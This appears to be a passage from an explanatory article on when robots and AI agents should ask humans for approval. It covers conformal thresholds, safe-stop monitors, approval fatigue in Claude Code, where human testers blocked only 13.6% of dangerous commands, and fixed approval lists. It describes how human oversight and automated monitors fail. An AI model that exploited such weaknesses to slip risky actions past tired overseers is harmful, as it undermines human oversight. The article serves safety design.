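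Derner fitted the system on household instructions and tested it with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. Neither the system nor a rule based on KnowNo's carried out any of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six set-ups. Derner's system averaged fewer penalty points than that rule on household instructions (0.28 against 0.40), but the two were almost equal in two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot. Because of its caution, Derner's system immediately carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when Derner simply asked the model what to do. All the tests used text and scripted replies, so they don't show how a robot or a busy nurse would perform.

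Gaus and colleagues also found that the threshold deserves more attention than the method of estimating uncertainty, because seven methods led to nearly the same decisions about when to act. When the software acted only on the 10% of predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%, so about one in five of those predictions was still wrong.

### Where the robot waits

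A robot also has to do something while it waits for an answer. In a simulation by Gaus and colleagues, collisions and costs rose substantially when an uncertain robot drove straight on instead of waiting safely. But waiting isn't always safe. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (September 2026) describes a project with Siemens on whether a humanoid can stop without hurting anyone. The robot's fallback is to stand with its arms at its sides, which could be dangerous if it is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people.

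*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes PRISM, a monitor trained in simulation to predict whether a robot could stop safely from its current state. PRISM currently warns a human operator, but the researchers also propose using it before anyone presses the stop button, to keep the robot out of states where it couldn't stop safely. PRISM doesn't estimate whether the robot has understood its task, so a care robot would need a separate check for that. For example, it should ask which resident wants the soup before it picks up the bowl.

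### When people stop reading the question

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the nurse sometimes answers wrongly, the robot's overall error rate can be as high as *e* + *aw*, where *a* is the share of cases in which the robot asks and *w* is the share of its questions that the nurse gets wrong. Suppose that with *e* = 0.01 the robot asks about 60% of cups, and the nurse, tired of questions, gets 5% of them wrong. The error rate could then reach 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.04. With *e* = 0.02, the robot might ask about only 20% of cups, and a more attentive nurse might get 2% of the questions wrong, so the error rate would be at most 0.024. In this invented example, the stricter setting has the higher maximum error rate.

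The best recent figures on how people respond to approval requests come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, used to ask its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

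In a more telling test, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a company that wrote about Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and nurses looking at tablets may behave differently from programmers reading commands. But a medicine round of forty cups would bring a nurse worryingly close to the 50 requests after which the testers blocked only about 5%.

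### Fixed approval lists

The simplest alternative to a confidence threshold is a list of actions that always need approval. A care home might list handing over any medicine, opening an outside door and carrying anything hot. The main advantage is that staff can catch mistakes the robot is confident about, because it must ask a nurse before handing over any pill, even when KnowNo's set contains only one action. The home also needs no calibration data to write the list, and staff know in advance what the robot will ask about.

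A list covers only the actions somebody thought of, and the robot has to ask just as many questions even as it improves. Claude Code's original rule was an extreme case, because it required approval for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

The list also has to work without the model's judgement. In one of the systems that Derner tested, the model had to answer three fixed questions in order: whether an instruction was unsafe, impossible or ambiguous. The system still carried out five of 852 unsafe instructions across the six set-ups, because fixed questions don't help much when the model answers them wrongly. A medicine cupboard that opens only with a nurse's badge doesn't depend on the model's answers.

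A care home could require the robot to always ask before severe or irreversible actions, and use a confidence threshold for everything else. The robot would bring a blanket without asking if it was fairly sure which resident wanted one, leaving the nurse more attention for the pills. The wording of the questions may also help. If the robot asks "Thickened or plain water?" instead of "Approve?", the nurse has to choose and can't just press the same button every time.

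The home should also test how many questions a nurse can answer properly in a shift by including some whose answers it already knows. If the robot needs to ask more than that to reach a safe error rate, lowering *e* will only add to her workload, and the home should leave the task to people until the robot improves.
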